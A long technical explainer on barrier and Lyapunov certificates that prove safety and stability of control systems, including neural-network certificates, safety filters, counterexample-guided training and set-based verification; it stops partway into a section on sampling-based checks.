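# Learned barrier and Lyapunov certificates: safety guarantees without a time limit for neural controllers

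## How a function of the state can guarantee safety with no time limit

A safety certificate for a control system is a function that assigns a number to every state the system can be in. If a few inequalities involving that number hold at all the relevant states, they guarantee a property of the system's behavior for all future time. The two best-known kinds are Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system settles at a target, and barrier functions, which prove that it never enters a forbidden region. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov developed the first kind in the 1890s. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the second in 2004 as barrier certificates, and over roughly the next decade Aaron Ames and others adapted it to systems whose controls the designer has yet to choose. For most of this history engineers built certificates by hand, but researchers now also train neural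 networks to serve as certificates, mostly for controllers that are neural networks too.

*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tabulates what each family of learning methods can guarantee about the finished system. For model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error without a model of what it is controlling, the table lists "none intrinsic". Any guarantee for such a controller must therefore come from a separate argument.

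### States, controllers and unsafe sets

The argument starts from a mathematical model of the system. In the model, the state x is the list of numbers that determines how the system evolves, given its inputs. A drone's state would include velocity and orientation as well as position, since two drones at the same position with different velocities will move differently. A controller is a rule π that chooses an input u = π(x) from the current state. The system and its controller together form a closed-loop system, in which the current state determines all later states.

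The closed loop can be modeled in discrete time as a map F from each state to the next, or in continuous time as a differential equation, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). Engineers use both because software acts in steps on machinery that moves continuously. A discrete-time proof covers only the sampling instants, and *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) cautions that in practice the intervals between them need separate attention.

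The specification then names an initial set, where the system may start, and an unsafe set, which it must never enter. The system is safe if no trajectory from the initial set ever reaches the unsafe set. This is hard to prove because it must hold for all future time. One can simulate the next hundred steps, or compute every state reachable within them, but the conclusion then covers only those hundred steps. Extending the computation to all future time does not work in general. Abate, Bogomolov and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Reach Set Computation via Neural Barrier Certificates* that the question of which states a system eventually reaches is undecidable outside a restricted class of linear models, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every system.

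### A car and a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall, in metres, and its speed v. The brakes can slow the car at up to a = 5 m/s². The unsafe states are those with d < 0, where the bumper has passed the surface of the wall. A car that stops just touching the wall counts as safe.

Suppose the car is moving at 20 m/s and is 30 m from the wall. It passes a one-second check, since even without braking it covers only 20 m in that time. But stopping from speed v takes a distance of v²/(2a), which here is 40 m, so even with full braking from the start, the car reaches the wall after two seconds, at 10 m/s. In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2022) call states like this one irrecoverable, meaning that they are safe at the moment but lead to an unsafe state whatever the controller does.

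A longer check would have caught the problem. Full braking stops this car in four seconds from 20 m/s, so a four-second horizon is enough at that speed (40 m/s would require eight). The check is conclusive because the trajectory ends in a state where nothing further happens, not because the horizon is long. Many systems never reach such a state, such as a drone holding its position in gusty air. They need a forward-invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. If that set contains all the initial states and none of the unsafe ones, the system stays safe forever.

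For the car, the natural candidate is the set of states in which the stopping distance fits into the distance that remains. As a function,

B(d, v) = v²/(2a) − d.

B is the number of metres by which the car would overrun the wall if it braked fully from now on. At 20 m/s, B is +10 when the car is 30 m from the wall and −10 when it is 50 m away. Every unsafe state has B > 0, because d is negative there and the first term is never negative.

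Full braking keeps B from rising. Over a step of τ seconds the speed drops to v − aτ and the distance to d − vτ + aτ²/2, so

B(next) = (v − aτ)²/(2a) − (d − vτ + aτ²/2)
= v²/(2a) − vτ + aτ²/2 − d + vτ − aτ²/2
= B(now).

If the car stops partway through the step, it has travelled v²/(2a) metres and its speed is zero, so B is again unchanged. Each metre travelled shortens both the remaining road and the stopping distance by one metre.

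The proof of safety is now a short induction. Let the car start with B ≤ 0 and brake fully. If B ≤ 0 at step k, the calculation gives B ≤ 0 at step k + 1. It holds at step 0, so it holds at every step. And B ≤ 0 means d ≥ v²/(2a) ≥ 0, so the car is never in the wall, at step ten or at step ten billion. The argument looks only one step ahead, but it does so from all the states in the set at once, and that is how it gets rid of the horizon. (The gaps between steps are harmless here, because the distance never grows: if d ≥ 0 at the end of a step, it was so throughout. A drone could dip into a forbidden zone and out again within one step.)

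The proof holds for any controller that, from each state with B ≤ 0, picks an input whose next state also has B ≤ 0, so the car does not have to brake from the start. Full braking shows that such an input always exists. Luo and Ma use the same freedom while a controller is still learning. Their algorithm samples exploratory actions and takes one that keeps the system inside the certified set. If none of the samples does, it uses a policy that already has a certificate.

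### The general conditions

Nothing in the induction depended on cars. For a discrete-time closed loop F, a barrier function is any function B of the state with these properties:

1. B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state.
2. B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
3. Whenever B(x) ≤ 0, also B(F(x)) ≤ 0.

The third condition makes the set where B ≤ 0 forward-invariant, and the other two ensure that the initial states are inside this set and the unsafe states are outside it. Much of the literature uses the equivalent convention h = −B, so the certified set is where h ≥ 0.

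In continuous time there is no next state, and the third condition becomes one about the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. A common form is

dB/dt ≤ −γB, for some constant γ > 0.

The survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) states the condition more generally, replacing γB with any increasing function of B that is zero at B = 0. The simple form works because the derivative of e^{γt}B is e^{γt}(dB/dt + γB), which the condition makes zero or negative. Therefore B(t) ≤ e^{−γt}B(0), so if B starts at or below zero, it stays there for as long as the differential equation has a solution.

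Without the term −γB, the condition would be close to useless for the car. If u is the braking actually applied, then dB/dt = v(1 − u/a). Requiring dB/dt ≤ 0 everywhere, as earlier work did, would mean full braking at every speed above zero, even a kilometre from the wall. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) relaxed the condition for this reason. B may rise while it is below zero, but the maximum rate shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. For the car, the relaxed condition is u ≥ a(1 + γB/v). With γ = 1 per second and a speed of 20 m/s, it requires no braking at 60 m from the wall, 2.5 m/s² at 50 m, and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m, where B reaches zero.

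Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) point out a second benefit in *Control Barrier Functions*, a later overview. If the inequality also holds outside the certified set, a positive B shrinks towards zero, so a system that a disturbance has pushed out of the set drifts back. The car does not get this benefit, because when B > 0 the formula requires more than full braking.

In continuous time, the third condition only has to hold on the boundary of the set. Mitio Nagumo proved in the 1940s that it is enough for dB/dt ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, provided the gradient of B does not vanish there. Without that proviso, a system can pass the test and still leave the set. For example, suppose the state is a single number x that grows at rate 1, and B = x³. At x = 0, dB/dt = 3x² = 0, so the boundary test passes, but the state still leaves the set x ≤ 0. In discrete time, checking the boundary is not enough,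 because one step can carry the state from deep inside the set to outside it.

The third condition must hold at every state in the certified set, but it may fail outside the set without harm because the system never gets there. Suppose the car's controller brakes fully except at speeds from 9.99 to 10 m/s, where it releases the brake. If test states have speeds spread evenly from 0 to 40 m/s, about one in 4,000 shows the fault. A car that starts at 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, where B = 0, slows to exactly 10 m/s after two seconds and is then 10 m from the wall. The brake releases, so the car stays at 10 m/s and hits the wall one second later. The induction uses the third condition at every state the system visits, and the dynamics can funnel trajectories from a large region into a very small one. A success rate of 99.97 per cent over sampled states is therefore very weak evidence of the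 share of trajectories that stay safe.

### Lyapunov functions and what convergence adds

A Lyapunov function V certifies that a system approaches a target state x* and stays there. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, give the usual conditions: V(x*) = 0, and at every other state in the region under study, V(x) > 0 and dV/dt < 0. V is usually compared to energy in a system with friction, because it decreases along every trajectory toward the target and is zero only there.

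These conditions also yield invariant sets. For a number c, the sublevel set of V is the set of states with V(x) ≤ c. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c and V never rises. So V − c is a barrier function for any c small enough that no unsafe state has V ≤ c, and one Lyapunov function supplies a family of barriers, as Dawson and colleagues note. The sublevel set has to lie wholly inside the region where the conditions hold. Otherwise a trajectory could leave that region while V is still falling and reach states where nothing has been proved. For the same reason, a Lyapunov function on its own shows only that some region of attraction exists, meaning a set of starting states from which the system converges to the target. To show that a particular set of starting states belongs to it, Edwards and colleagues require a sublevel set that contains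 all of them and on which the conditions hold throughout.

Stability and safety can each hold without the other. Take a cruise control that changes the speed at a rate −k(v − v_ref), where v_ref is the speed the driver has set. With the speed alone as the state, V = (v − v_ref)² satisfies dV/dt = −2kV, so the speed converges exponentially to v_ref. If v_ref is 20 m/s and there is a wall ahead, the car is stable in this sense but still hits the wall. A parked car is safe but never approaches the set speed. Convergence adds to a barrier the guarantee that the system approaches its target and returns to it after a moderate push. Ames and colleagues compare this to Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction for computer programs between safety (bad things do not happen) and liveness (good things eventually do).

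A Lyapunov function makes all of its sublevel sets invariant, which is more than safety requires, since one invariant set is enough. A walking robot or a patrolling drone has no resting state to converge to but can still be safe. A barrier function is the natural certificate for such machines, because a Lyapunov function for a fixed target would also require them to converge to that target.

### Safety filters and the limits of the brakes

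So far the controller has been fixed. If the input is still free, the corresponding certificate is a control barrier function, which requires that some allowed input satisfy the barrier condition at every relevant state. In discrete time, *Control Closure Certificates* (2025) requires that for each state with B(x) ≤ 0 there is an input u with B(f(x, u)) ≤ 0. A controller that chooses such an input at each state keeps the system safe.

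The main practical use is the safety filter, a component that sits between a controller and the machine. The controller proposes an input. The filter passes on the nearest input that satisfies the barrier condition, by solving

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖² over the allowed inputs u,
subject to ∇B(x)·f(x, u) ≤ −γB(x),

where the left side of the constraint is simply dB/dt written out. For a large class of machines the input enters f linearly. The constraint is then linear in u and the objective quadratic, which makes this a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve fast enough to do it afresh at every control step. The proposing controller can be anything at all, including a neural network about which nobody can prove a thing.

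For the car, the program has a closed-form solution. The filter requires braking of at least a(1 + γB/v), which is 2.5 m/s² at 20 m/s and 50 m with γ = 1. If the controller proposes 4 m/s², the filter leaves it unchanged; if it proposes to coast, the filter applies 2.5 m/s². Since B ≤ 0 inside the certified set, the required braking never exceeds a there, so the program always has a solution.

That last property depends on the choice of B, and the obvious barrier for "do not hit the wall" lacks it. That barrier is B = −d, which is positive exactly on the unsafe states. Its rate of change is v, so the constraint is v ≤ γd, which does not include the braking input. With γ = 1, a car doing 20 m/s 30 m from the wall satisfies the constraint with any input, even full throttle. At the same speed but 19 m away, every input violates the constraint, so the filter has no solution.

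Braking changes the distance only through the speed, so it does not appear in the rate of change of a barrier based on distance alone. A standard repair is to turn the constraint v ≤ γd into a new barrier, B₂ = v − γd, whose rate of change, γv − u, includes the braking u. At the edge of the new set, where B₂ = 0, the filter needs u ≥ γv. This would be enough if braking were unlimited, but with γ = 1 and a speed of 20 m/s it requires 20 m/s², four times what the car has. Lowering γ to 0.25 reduces the requirement to exactly 5 m/s² at that speed, but the car must then stay 80 m from the wall when 40 m would be enough. The barrier should therefore include the input limits from the beginning, as v²/(2a) − d does, where a is the braking limit.

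Ames and colleagues ran into the same problem in their 2016 paper when simulating adaptive cruise control. Their first barrier set a following distance of 1.8 seconds' travel behind the car in front. The filter kept that distance, but it had to accelerate and brake beyond typical comfort limits because the barrier didn't account for them. They then built a second barrier based on the available braking force. Their lane-keeping example applies the car's formula to sideways motion, taking the squared lateral speed divided by twice the maximum lateral acceleration and subtracting the distance left to the edge of the lane.

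It is simple to check whether the filter has a solution at a given state. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) treats filters with one barrier constraint and separate limits on each input. Such a filter has a solution exactly when the constraint is satisfied with every input set to whichever of its limits helps the constraint most. The test lets the machine's software distinguish a lack of control authority from a numerical failure in the solver, which calls for a different response. The paper states that passing the test at one state does not establish that the system can keep passing it. For example, the car with B = −d passes at 30 m but fails at 19 m.

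Ruling this out requires showing that B is a control barrier function under the actual input limits at every state of the certified set. The definition already includes these limits, as *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) observes, because it only considers admissible inputs. The hard part is verifying that B meets the definition, which *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls "notoriously challenging" for nonlinear systems with tight input bounds.

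The 2019 overview by Ames and colleagues gives a general recipe for building the limits in. It takes a fallback manoeuvre that respects the limits, such as hard braking or a swerve, and defines B(x) as minus the smallest safety margin the system would ever have if it carried out that manoeuvre from x onwards. With full braking as the manoeuvre and d as the margin, the smallest margin is d − v²/(2a), so the recipe gives exactly the car's barrier. The smallest margin over an infinite future has a simple formula for the car and a few other systems. For the rest, one has to simulate the manoeuvre over a finite horizon and approximate the gradient that the quadratic program needs, and the computation becomes heavy as the number of state variables grows.

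Safety can also conflict with reaching a goal. A common design puts a Lyapunov condition and a barrier condition into the same quadratic program and relaxes the Lyapunov condition whenever the two conflict. The cruise control then departs from its set speed to keep a safe distance. Dawson and colleagues warn that the system can also get stuck in a state from which no safe direction leads closer to the goal. Some of these conflicts remain whatever functions are chosen. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, show that if part of the unsafe set is a bounded island, such as a pillar in the middle of a room, then no Lyapunov function and barrier function exist for which some input can always satisfy both conditions with a margin.

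### Why existence theorems do not produce certificates

A certificate proves that a system is safe, and a converse theorem states that a safe system must have a certificate. In discrete time the proof is short. Let R be the set of all states that the system can reach from its initial states, and let B = −1 on R and B = +1 everywhere else. B meets all three conditions because R contains the initial states, contains no unsafe states (the system is safe), and contains the successor of every state in R. *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) accordingly states that a discrete-time system has a barrier certificate if and only if it is safe.

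The proof also shows why the theorem does not help find a certificate. Writing down this B requires knowing R, and anyone who knew R could check directly whether it contains an unsafe state.

In continuous time, B must be smooth enough to have a derivative, and some safe systems have no certificate under Prajna and Jadbabaie's original definition. In the present sign convention, that definition requires dB/dt to be strictly negative wherever B = 0. One example is a system in which nothing moves, the initial state is 0, and the unsafe set is the interval from 1 to 2. The system is safe because the state never leaves 0. But a continuous B that is at most zero at 0 and positive at 1 must equal zero either at 0 or somewhere between 0 and 1. At that point dB/dt is zero because nothing moves, so no B can meet the strict condition. Edwards and colleagues remark in passing that certificates of this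 form exist for any safe system, but this example shows that they do not always exist.

*Converse Theorems for Safety and Barrier Certificates* (Ratschan, 2017) supplies the missing hypothesis, robust safety. A system is robustly safe if it stays safe even when errors up to some small fixed size disturb its dynamics at every moment. (The motionless system is not, because even the slightest steady drift eventually carries it to 1.) If a system is robustly safe, its set of safe states is bounded, and the initial and unsafe sets do not touch, then a smooth barrier certificate exists. The construction takes the set of states reachable under such errors, measures how long each nearby trajectory needs to cross that set's boundary, and smooths the result. The certificate therefore again describes the reachable set, slightly enlarged. For systems that are safe but not robustly safe, *On the Converse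 Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions* (2022) shows that a barrier function with the usual properties may not exist, and introduces time-varying barrier functions instead.

Control barrier functions also have a converse theorem. If a closed, bounded set has a smooth boundary and some controller keeps the system inside it, then the function that describes the set is a control barrier function for it. Ames and colleagues cite this as evidence that the conditions are as weak as they could be. The converse can fail for unbounded sets, and Mestres and Cortés give an example of a set described by two functions, only one of which is a control barrier function. Even where the theorem applies, it requires a set that some controller can keep invariant, which designers rarely have. They start with the set they want the system to stay in (d ≥ 0 for the car) and have to find an invariant set inside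 it.

The converse theorems give a reason to search for a barrier certificate, because a robustly safe system with a bounded safe set has one. Abate and colleagues observe that a computer can in many cases check a proposed certificate efficiently, but that finding one is much harder. Before neural networks, the main automatic method was to write B as a polynomial and solve for its coefficients. According to Dawson and colleagues, this works only for polynomial dynamics and scales poorly with the number of state variables. Otherwise, an engineer had to guess a suitable B, such as v²/(2a) − d for a car.

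## Training a neural certificate and its controller

Sum-of-squares programming is the standard method for finding polynomial certificates. It requires a function to be a sum of squared polynomials, which is a stricter condition than never being negative. For instance, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y². A computer can search efficiently for coefficients that make both V and −dV/dt sums of squares. If it finds them, the sums of squares prove the Lyapunov conditions.

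The restriction to polynomial dynamics rules out even a pendulum, unless someone first approximates the sine in its equation with a polynomial. Dawson and colleagues add that the search is efficient only when either the certificate or the controller is already known. The search scales poorly because the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of variables. A polynomial of degree 6 has 28 coefficients in 2 variables and 18,564 in 12 variables, whereas connecting 12 inputs to a layer of 64 neurons takes 768 weights.

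Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, cite proofs that some very simple systems converge to their target from every state but have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. Even when a polynomial Lyapunov function exists, its sublevel sets can fit the region of attraction poorly. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) point out in *The Lyapunov Neural Network* that the sublevel sets of a quadratic V are ellipsoids, so if the true region of attraction is lopsided, much of it lies outside the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it.

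A neural network can represent a much wider range of shapes, but it lacks a built-in proof. Training only produces a candidate certificate, and a separate method has to prove that the conditions hold at every state.

### The certificate loss

Training needs a single number to minimise. Each condition on B therefore becomes a penalty, which is zero at states where the condition holds and otherwise grows with the violation. For a barrier function the loss is

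L = w₁ · (average of max(0, B) over sampled initial states)
+ w₂ · (average of max(0, ε − B) over sampled unsafe states)
+ w₃ · (average of max(0, dB/dt + γB) over all sampled states),

where the designer picks the weights w and a small margin ε > 0.

Suppose B = −0.2 and dB/dt = 0.5 at a sampled state, with γ = 1. The barrier condition limits dB/dt to at most −γB = 0.2, so the penalty is max(0, 0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights so that B rises more slowly at this state or has a lower value there. The penalty is zero once dB/dt + B is zero or less.

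The samples don't need labels giving the correct values of B. The rate dB/dt equals ∇B(x)·f(x, π(x)), where the gradient comes from automatic differentiation of the network and f comes from the model of the system. Because this rate depends on the gradient of B, continuous-time certificates use smooth activation functions such as tanh. In discrete time B only has to be continuous, so the network can use ReLU, which outputs max(0, z) for input z and takes less compute.

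The margin ε is needed because without it the function B = 0 has zero loss on any system, safe or not. The Lyapunov loss of Chang and colleagues has the same trivial minimum at V = 0. It averages max(0, −V) + max(0, dV/dt) over the samples and adds V(x*)². Many designers therefore build some of the conditions into the network. Richards and colleagues set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), where φ is a network whose layers output zero only for a zero input. If the target is at the origin, V is zero there and positive elsewhere for any weights, so training only has to make V decrease along trajectories.

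### Three ways to treat the controller

If the controller already exists, the closed loop is fixed and training adjusts only the certificate. Richards and colleagues treat this case as a classification problem. They call a state safe if the system converges when started there, and they train V so that one of its level sets fits the border between safe and unsafe states. According to Dawson and colleagues, the method grows its estimate of the region of attraction outwards from the target, and it outperformed both sum-of-squares and linearisation on a simulated pendulum. Changing V cannot enlarge the controller's actual region of attraction, which may be tiny or nonexistent if the controller is poor.

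Alternatively, the certificate can imply a controller. Dawson and colleagues train a Lyapunov function for a pendulum whose torque is still free. V is a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the training data are 10,000 states drawn uniformly. At each one, a quadratic program like the one in a safety filter looks for the smallest torque u that satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −V + r, with r ≥ 0,

where r is a slack variable that the program pays heavily to use. The average slack goes into the loss with a weight of 1,000, so training reshapes V until an affordable torque exists at nearly every sample. The same program then serves as the controller, and in simulation it brought the pendulum to its target.

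The survey's satellite example does the same for a barrier function. A chaser satellite must stay between 0.25 and 1.5 units from its target. Its state has six numbers (relative position and velocity), B has two hidden layers of 256 units, and the example uses 100,000 samples. The program now looks for the thrust nearest to the output of a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller computed from a linear model. The survey shows a trajectory that stays within both distance limits.

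The satellite loss also penalises B > 0 at every sampled safe state, but with limited thrust no barrier function can have B ≤ 0 at all of them. A chaser just inside the outer limit and moving outwards fast cannot avoid crossing it, like the car 30 m from the wall. The penalties therefore conflict, and training ends in a compromise between them.

In joint training, the controller is a second function with its own weights, and a single loss trains both it and the certificate. If V rises at some sample, gradient descent can reshape V or change the control input there. Dawson and colleagues credit Chang and colleagues with the first method of this kind. The certificate loss can be the only training signal, or the designer can add other terms. One such term penalises the difference from an expert controller that is too slow to run on board. Another is the reward from reinforcement learning, but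 reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume no model of the dynamics, so dV/dt has to be estimated from observed trajectories.

### Why zero loss is not a proof

The loss measures violations only at the samples. In the pendulum's two dimensions, 10,000 samples are about as dense as a grid with 100 points per axis. In the satellite's six dimensions, 100,000 samples correspond to fewer than seven points per axis, which leaves large gaps. Even in two dimensions, 10,000 uniformly random samples have a 37 per cent chance of missing a faulty patch that covers one ten-thousandth of the space. Such a patch can be fatal, as with the car whose brake released in a narrow band of speeds.

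More samples do not always help. Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PolarNet*, describe a failure in which the loss can be zero at every state. Their example has a single state variable x, a target at 0 and the candidate V(x) = x² + sin²(πx). This V is zero only at the target, but for positive x it has a local peak at P ≈ 0.56 and a local dip at Q ≈ 0.90. Suppose the controller outputs zero there, which leaves

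dx/dt = −x(x − P)(x − Q).

The state moves towards 0 from below P and towards Q from anywhere above P. V decreases along both motions, so dV/dt is negative at every positive state except P and Q, where it is zero. The penalty max(0, dV/dt) is therefore zero at every positive state. Yet a system that starts at x = 0.7 settles at Q = 0.90 instead of 0.

Joint training is prone to this failure because the loss pushes the controller to steer downhill on whatever shape V currently has, even into a false dip. A margin in the penalty and an active search for violations both make the failure less likely, but Zhong and colleagues found that neither rules it out. They instead set V(x) = ‖Ψ(x)‖², where Ψ is an invertible network with Ψ(0) = 0, so that V has no flat point except at the target. In a two-dimensional test designed to provoke the failure, an earlier architecture left some trajectories stranded.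 Replacing only its V network with the new one produced a controller that stabilised the system in simulation. The new architecture does not guarantee that V decreases along trajectories, so this still needs to be checked after training.

### The counterexample-guided loop

Chang and colleagues deal with the gaps between samples by alternating training with a complete check. Their procedure runs as follows.

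1. Draw 500 to 1,000 random states from the region of interest. Give V random weights and start the controller as a linear-quadratic regulator.
2. Adjust V and the controller by gradient descent on the loss over the collected states.
3. Pass both to a verifier. It searches the whole region, except for a tiny ball around the target, for states where V ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0.
4. If the verifier returns counterexamples, add them to the collected states and go back to step 2. If it proves that there are none, stop.

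The counterexamples concentrate training on the states where the candidate fails. The verifier in this work, a solver called dReal, sometimes returns a state that violates none of the conditions, but it never misses a real violation. Its mistakes therefore slow the loop without affecting soundness. The loop is not guaranteed to end, because fixing one violation can create another.

The loop is older than neural certificates. Dawson and colleagues describe an earlier version in which a linear program chose the coefficients for combining fixed basis functions into a candidate. If the program had no solution, the engineer learned only that the basis was unsuitable.

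Chang and colleagues tested four systems. Training and checking took 26 seconds for an inverted pendulum and 37 seconds for a vehicle following a circular path, each with two state variables. A hovering ducted fan with six state variables took 25 minutes, and a two-link balancing robot with four took an hour and 48 minutes. They report regions of attraction 300 to 600 per cent larger than those of the linear-quadratic regulator. Although the certificates were neural networks, the controllers were almost always linear.

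Three of the four results have caveats. For the fan and the balancing robot, Chang and colleagues relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in the solver. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out an error in the published code for the vehicle. The code forces the steering input to zero at the target, but a vehicle following a circle has to keep steering. The closed loop therefore cannot stay at the target, and the stability guarantee is void.

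### Cheap searches during training, one proof at the end

Running a complete verifier in every training round takes a lot of computation. In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) instead use a gradient search during training. The search starts from a batch of random states and moves each one a few steps in the direction in which the violation of the certificate's conditions grows fastest. The final states join the training set. A graphics processor can do this for many states at once. The search can miss violations, so a complete verifier checks the result after training.

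This made neural controllers practical, including those that receive only part of the state. For these, Yang and colleagues train a third network, an observer, to estimate the state from measurements. The certificate then has to cover the estimation error as well as the true state, which doubles the number of dimensions. Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum with full state information and 94 seconds when the controller measured only the pendulum's angle. It took 1.1 hours for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, which has six state variables, and 8.9 hours for a version that relies on six lidar beams and has eight dimensions to check.

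### The size of the certified set

A valid certificate can still cover too few states to be useful. For the car that brakes at up to 5 m/s², B = v²/2 − d is a valid barrier function, because it amounts to assuming that the car can brake at only 1 m/s². At 20 m/s it certifies the car only from 200 m away, although 40 m would be enough. If the initial states are far from the wall, both this barrier and the better one, v²/10 − d, can have zero loss. The penalties don't favour the larger set, so training needs a separate goal for size. Chang and colleagues already included a term for this, which controls how quickly V rises with distance from the target.

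Yang and colleagues found that the usual procedure also certified a smaller region than necessary. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a box and then certified the largest sublevel set of V that fitted inside it. For example, a two-dimensional system might shrink its state by a tenth at every step, with V = x₁² + x₂² and a box from −1 to 1 on each axis. Every state in the box converges without leaving it, but the largest sublevel set that fits is the unit disc, which covers 79 per cent of the box. The corresponding ball fills 8 per cent of the box in six dimensions and 0.03 per cent in twelve.

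Requiring a decrease throughout the box causes a second problem, since the box may contain states from which the system does not converge. No valid V can decrease along the whole of such a trajectory if it stays in the box. Yang and colleagues therefore certify the part of the box where V < ρ, for some level ρ, and penalise violations only there. The penalty at a state is

max(0, min(max(0, F) + c₀H, ρ − V)).

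F is positive if V fails to shrink by a fixed fraction in one step, H is how far the next state lies outside the box, and c₀ > 0 is a weight. When V ≥ ρ, the last entry is zero or negative and the penalty disappears. Another term makes the set grow. The designer picks states that the set should contain, and each adds max(0, V/ρ − 1) to the loss, so a state with V = 3 adds 0.5 when ρ = 2.

Yang and colleagues obtained a verified region for the quadrotor only with the new penalty. When they instead required V to decrease throughout the box, the gradient search kept finding violations during training. On the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, their certified regions contained those from all the earlier methods they compared against.

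The designer still has to choose the box, and training still needs a good starting controller. Li and colleagues address both with a theorem by Vladimir Zubov about functions W that are 0 at the target and approach 1 exactly at the border of the region of attraction. One such function is

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs along the trajectory from x over all future time, the target is at the origin, and a and p are positive constants. If the system converges fast enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If it never converges, the integral is infinite and W is 1.

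The one-dimensional system dx/dt = −x + x³ shows how this locates the border. It converges to 0 from every x between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²), which gives W = x²/(2 − x²). W is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9 and 0.96 at 0.99, and reaches 1 at the border. An ordinary Lyapunov function for the same system, such as V = x², has no special value at the border.

In the first stage of training, Li and colleagues fit a network to W and train the controller alongside it. They simulate only a short stretch of each trajectory and use the network's value at the end of that stretch to account for the rest. Half the samples come from inside the current estimate of the region and half from places where W is close to 1. With only outside samples, the region can collapse onto the target, and it doesn't grow if all the samples come from inside. Uniform sampling fails as the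 dimension rises because the region can fill very little of the training box. For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1 per cent of it. The box expands during training to include the farthest points that converging trajectories reach. A second stage removes counterexamples with a gradient search.

The paper reports regions 5 to 150,000 times larger in volume than those of earlier methods, although its results include a gain of only 2.3 times. Volume ratios grow quickly with dimension, so the table also gives the equivalent scaling factor along each axis.

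| System | State variables | Volume relative to best earlier method | Equivalent stretch per axis | Strongest check passed on the full region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator (a mass pushed along a line) | 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | Formal proof |
| Path following, larger steering limit | 2 | 5 | 2.3 | Formal proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 330 | 4.3 | Formal proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft, planar | 6 | 380 | 2.7 | Gradient search |
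| Quadrotor, planar | 6 | 150,000 | 7.3 | Gradient search |

The largest proven gain is therefore 330, and in that case the best earlier method had succeeded in only one of five training runs. For the planar quadrotor, Li and colleagues formally proved only that a smaller sublevel set is invariant. They also trained a controller for a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables. More than a million simulated trajectories from its estimated region all converged, but longer gradient searches often still found violations of the Lyapunov condition.

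The ablation tests show that a controller can perform well in simulation even when its certificate fails. After the first stage alone, the controllers for the cart and the planar quadrotor passed the trajectory test in every run, but every candidate V failed the gradient search. Counterexample training without the first stage failed all the tests.

### Putting whole regions into the loss

A loss computed at individual points still doesn't guarantee that the certificate's conditions hold over whole regions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) closes this gap by computing the loss on sets. The method passes a whole set of states through the network at once and obtains guaranteed lower and upper limits on the output, B. The penalty is max(0, ε − lower limit of B) for the unsafe set and max(0,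 upper limit of B) for the initial set.

The condition on dB/dt takes more work to enforce because, in this version of the barrier conditions, dB/dt must be negative wherever B = 0, and that surface moves with every weight update. At each training step, the algorithm splits the state space into pieces and discards those where B provably has no zero. It then computes an upper bound on dB/dt over each remaining piece and penalises any bound above −ε. A total loss of zero proves that B is a barrier function, so no separate verification is needed.

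The computed limits are looser than the true range, so a valid certificate can still have a positive loss. If dB/dt never exceeds −0.05 on some piece but the computed upper limit is 0.1, that piece adds 0.1 + ε to the loss. Splitting it into smaller pieces tightens the limit but makes each training step take longer.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested set-based training on 13 benchmark systems with two to nine state variables, using ten random initialisations for each. Every run produced a valid certificate, and average times ranged from half a second to 19 seconds. On a linear system with eight state variables, FOSSIL, a tool based on the counterexample-guided loop, succeeded in 80 per cent of runs and took 48 seconds on average, while set-based training took one second. But FOSSIL took only 0.1 seconds on a two-dimensional system with an exponential term, compared with 19 seconds for set-based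 training.

The perfect success rate depends on choosing a suitable network and splitting scheme for each system. In the ablation tests, varying these choices changed the success rate on the exponential system from 0 to 90 per cent. The networks in these tests were tiny, with at most ten neurons in a hidden layer. The method trains only the certificate, and the dynamics are fixed in advance, so any controller must already exist.

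## Checking a trained certificate at every state

Most training methods produce a candidate certificate that may violate the required conditions at states training never sampled. To compare ways of checking a candidate, we can write each condition as g(x) ≤ 0, where a positive g(x) is the size of the violation at state x. For the barrier condition, g = dB/dt + γB. A proof must show that g ≤ 0 at every state where the condition applies.

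### Random samples with a confidence level

The cheapest check draws N new states at random and evaluates g at each. If a share ε of all states violated the condition, the chance of drawing N states without hitting a violation would be (1 − ε)^N. Setting this chance equal to β and solving for N gives

N = ln β / ln(1 − ε), or roughly ln(1/β)/ε.

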